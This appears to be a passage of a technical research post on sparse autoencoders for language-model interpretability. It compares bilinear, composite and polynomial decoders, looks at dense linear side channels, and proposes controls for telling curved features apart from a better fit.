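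$$z_i=\mathbf{x}^\top W_i\,\mathbf{x},\qquad \mathbf{x}\mathbf{x}^\top\approx\sum_i z_iW_i .$$

In the simplest case, $W_i=\mathbf{w}_i\mathbf{w}_i^\top$ and the latent measures the squared length of the activation along one direction. A composite latent mixes several of these, so it can cover a plane or a larger subspace. The third type does not restrict the mixture.

Dooms and colleagues argue that one composite latent can capture a circle. If the circle is centred on zero, the latent identifies its plane but not the position on it, because the latent's value, $x_1^2+x_2^2$, is the same everywhere on the circle. With that latent alone, half of the squared size of the product matrix remains as error. Three latents reconstruct the products exactly, but opposite points still cannot be distinguished, because $\mathbf{x}$ and $-\mathbf{x}$ have the same products. The method is therefore better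 suited to finding the subspace of a curved feature than to replacing the SAE's reconstruction of it.

On Qwen 3.5 0.8B, the unrestricted latents had the lowest error, followed by the composite ones and then the single-direction ones. Most of these autoencoders also beat an ordinary TopK SAE with 32 active latents. To compare them, Dooms and colleagues converted the ordinary SAE's error into product space. If the activation and its reconstruction both have length 1 and the squared error between them is $s$, the error in the products is

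$$2s-\tfrac12 s^2 .$$

The papers plot these comparisons but don't list the values. For one larger autoencoder with 32,768 latents, Dooms and Gauderis report a product error of 0.14, which an ordinary SAE would match with $s\approx 0.07$.

The autoencoders being compared differ in sparsity and size. Bilinear latents have no cutoff, so nearly all of them are slightly active on every token. When Dooms and Gauderis added a TopK limit, they needed more than 500 active latents to compete with their other versions. The composite autoencoder has about 34 million weights in its two projection matrices, while an ordinary SAE with as many latents would have 17 million in total. The unrestricted version adds 134 million mixing weights, a thousand times as many as the composite version has, so its lower error may just be due to its size. The ordinary SAE was also trained for a different target, and in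 the 2025 comparison it was trained on only about 16 million tokens.

Neither paper separates linear from nonlinear error, and this can't be done directly because the output is a matrix, not an activation. One would first have to convert the matrix to an activation, for instance by taking its strongest direction and choosing a sign.

### Dense side channels

The low-rank dense channel that Engels and colleagues suggested, a linear path beside the SAE, can remove linear error from an existing SAE, but it can't touch the nonlinear part. Suppose the path adds $M\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{m}$ to the output. With the error split as before into $B\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{c}$ and $\mathbf{r}$, what remains is

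$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{e}-M\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{m}\|^2=\mathbb{E}\,\|(B-M)\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{c}-\mathbf{m}\|^2+\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{r}\|^2 .$$

There is no cross term because least squares leaves $\mathbf{r}$ uncorrelated with $\mathbf{x}$. The best choice is $M=B$ and $\mathbf{m}=\mathbf{c}$, which removes the first term. For the SAE with 16,000 latents in layer 20, this would lower the FVU from 0.311 to 0.122, and a low-rank path would lower it less.

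The result no longer holds if the SAE trains alongside the path, because the SAE then changes and so does its nonlinear error. The rank limit also becomes essential, since an unlimited path could copy the activation and leave the SAE nothing to reconstruct. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tests the smallest such path, a single direction that carries the most variance. SAEs trained with this path had 0.8% to 33.9% less error on the rest of the activation. When the path replaced one of the 64 active latents, 68% to 80% of this reduction remained in three models and 99.4% in Qwen 2.5 7B. The paper compares the total error of separately trained SAEs, so some of the reduction could be in the nonlinear error.

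A linear path from an earlier layer could predict some nonlinear error even in a fixed SAE, because the earlier activation is generally not a linear function of the current one. Engels and colleagues found that the SAE outputs of earlier components predicted between 4% and 14% of this error.

*ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) builds a path of this kind into training. It predicts each selected layer from the previous one with a linear map and trains an SAE on what the map misses. On Pythia-1.4B, this explained 78% to 86% of the variance, compared with 82% to 90% for ordinary SAEs. The figure is lower partly because each layer's reconstruction builds on the imperfect reconstruction of the one before. But the method preserved the model's predictions better in most tests that replaced several layers at once, so a linear path can be useful even when it increases the reconstruction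 error.

### What a nonlinear decoder costs

A flexible decoder can remove nonlinear error that has nothing to do with curved features. In the earlier example of three straight features 120° apart, the encoder reads an active feature as 1 or 0.5, depending on whether another is active too. A decoder that replaces each reading $h$ with

$$3h-2h^2$$

outputs 1 in both cases and removes the error completely. The model's features are all straight, and the squared term only corrects the encoder's mistake. A polynomial decoder that did reduce the nonlinear error in Gemma could be doing the same thing.

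The latents also become harder to interpret, because each one no longer stands for a single direction. In PolySAE, a latent's contribution depends on which other latents are active, and 64 active latents form 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples. Attributing effects to individual latents becomes harder too. If two latents contribute a product term, removing either one removes that term, so the effects of removing each one alone don't add up to the effect of removing both.

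Steering has the same problem, because the right vector to add depends on the rest of the activation. When Koromilas and colleagues steered GPT-2, they added only the two latents' linear directions, $\mathbf{a}_i+\mathbf{a}_j$, without the product terms. This raised the intended word's rank in 230 of 324 tests. The result supports PolySAE's linear directions but doesn't test the nonlinear part of the decoder.

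Many of the learned products may have no clear meaning. GPT-4o-mini rated how well 70,000 of them matched the compound concept their two latents would suggest, and 12% scored above 0.9. Bilinear latents can also combine unrelated concepts. One of the first four that Dooms and Gauderis show responds to "world" and "global" on one side and "believe" and "think" on the other. They think these concepts probably share a subspace but have no deeper connection.

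### Separating a curved feature from a better fit

A fair test would give the ordinary SAE about 450 more latents, to match PolySAE's extra weights on GPT-2, and give both dictionaries the same linear side channel. If PolySAE's advantage then disappears, its polynomial decoder was removing linear error, as with the parabola. Fitting a linear map to each dictionary's errors on new text would measure the nonlinear part directly. This would be easy, because PolySAE's code is public and its output is an ordinary activation vector.

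The next control is to test on data without curves. Dooms and Gauderis compared their autoencoders' error with the lowest error possible on random inputs. The autoencoders' error was lower at every size they tried, up to 64 latents per activation dimension. This shows that the autoencoders found structure, but it could consist of straight features. Sums of SAE latents with realistic sparsity would be a stricter control, because any advantage a nonlinear decoder has on them must come from something other than curvature.

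One could then add curves whose positions are known. The model that Michaud and colleagues use for activations suits this well:

$$\mathbf{x}=\sum_i S_i\mathbf{f}_i .$$

Each feature is usually absent, and when present, its values $\mathbf{f}_i$ lie in a subspace with basis $S_i$. Some features could be circles and others straight lines, with the same variance and frequency. A dictionary that recovers curved features should improve mostly on the circles, and its latents should identify each point's position on its circle.

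In a real language model, a recovered curve should also look the same after the autoencoder is retrained. Dooms and colleagues compared bilinear autoencoders that differed only in their sparsity penalty. Individual latents agreed by 15% to 50%, while their combined subspaces agreed by over 90% at similar sparsity. The subspaces are therefore better candidates than the individual latents for something the model uses.

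The most convincing control would be a causal test, which Dooms and colleagues leave to future work. One could train the dictionary on text without temperatures between 60 and 70°F, then steer the model along the learned curve through the gap. If the curve is a feature of the model, the model should predict the missing temperatures in order, and more reliably than when it is steered along a straight line or along a curve that an equally flexible decoder learned from data with only straight features.
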